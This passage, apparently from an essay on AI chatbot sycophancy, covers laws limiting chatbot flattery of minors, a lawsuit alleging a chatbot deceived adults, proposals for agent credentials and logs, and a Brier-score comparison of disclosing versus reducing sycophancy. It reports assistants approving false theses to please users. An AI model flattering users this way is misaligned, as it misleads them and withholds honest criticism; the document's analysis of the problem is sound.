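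Two other prohibitions bear on intellectual discussion. A chatbot may not present outputs to a minor as its personal opinions, so it could give a 17-year-old objections to an essay but not a verdict framed as its own view. The chatbot also may not use personal matters that the minor revealed in an earlier session. This might reduce the extra agreement that comes from stored profiles, although it is unclear whether a user's pet theory counts as a personal matter.

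The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An operator afraid of penalties might suppress even deserved praise. The ban doesn't protect adults once an operator has verified their age.

In September 2026, California passed another law, which requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and undergo an independent audit. Adults have to depend on more general laws. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging in part that its chatbot had deceived adults.

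Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents carry secure credentials identifying their developer, model version and main training data, and keep standardized logs of how they produced an answer. Interfaces would mark whether a statement came from a peer-reviewed consensus or from a collection of blogs. The public would help decide how reliable a system must be before anyone uses it in medicine or law.

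Credentials would help with sycophancy by letting users look up test results for the version they are using. The logs would help less because they record only the sources used in an answer, so they wouldn't show whether it should have used others. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records could enable surveillance. These are proposals, and none of the laws above requires them.

### Better disclosure or better behavior

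A disclosure can correct a user's confidence without improving the assistant's criticism. At π = 0.6, the assistant approves 64% of false theses whether or not the user knows about its sycophancy. An informed user will avoid believing those theses too firmly, but still won't hear what is wrong with them.

The table roughly compares the two remedies by Brier score, where lower is better. It assumes that half of all theses are true, that the user starts at 50%, and that the assistant judges as well as before when it isn't agreeing automatically.

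| What the user knows | Brier score at π = 0.6 | Brier score at π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| The sycophancy rate | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| The reply to the opposite view | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Someone who ignored the assistant and stayed at 50% would score 0.50, so a naive user of the very sycophantic assistant does worse than if they had never asked. Telling that user the rate of sycophancy improves the score to 0.42. Reducing the rate to 0.1 improves it to 0.24, even if the user isn't told the rate. Reducing sycophancy also doesn't depend on users reading a label, understanding it and applying it to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise recommend changing the models, for example by having them offer several perspectives or ask questions before validating the user. Dubois and colleagues suggest having models rephrase statements as questions.

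Some disclosure would still be needed even if assistants behaved better. A user who trusts a reliable assistant only because it is pleasant is right by luck, so their trust isn't warranted. Users may also leave a better assistant for a worse one, as Naveed and Fain's study suggests, since the objective version was trusted less. Published results would give users a reason to choose the better assistant that they couldn't get from talking to it.
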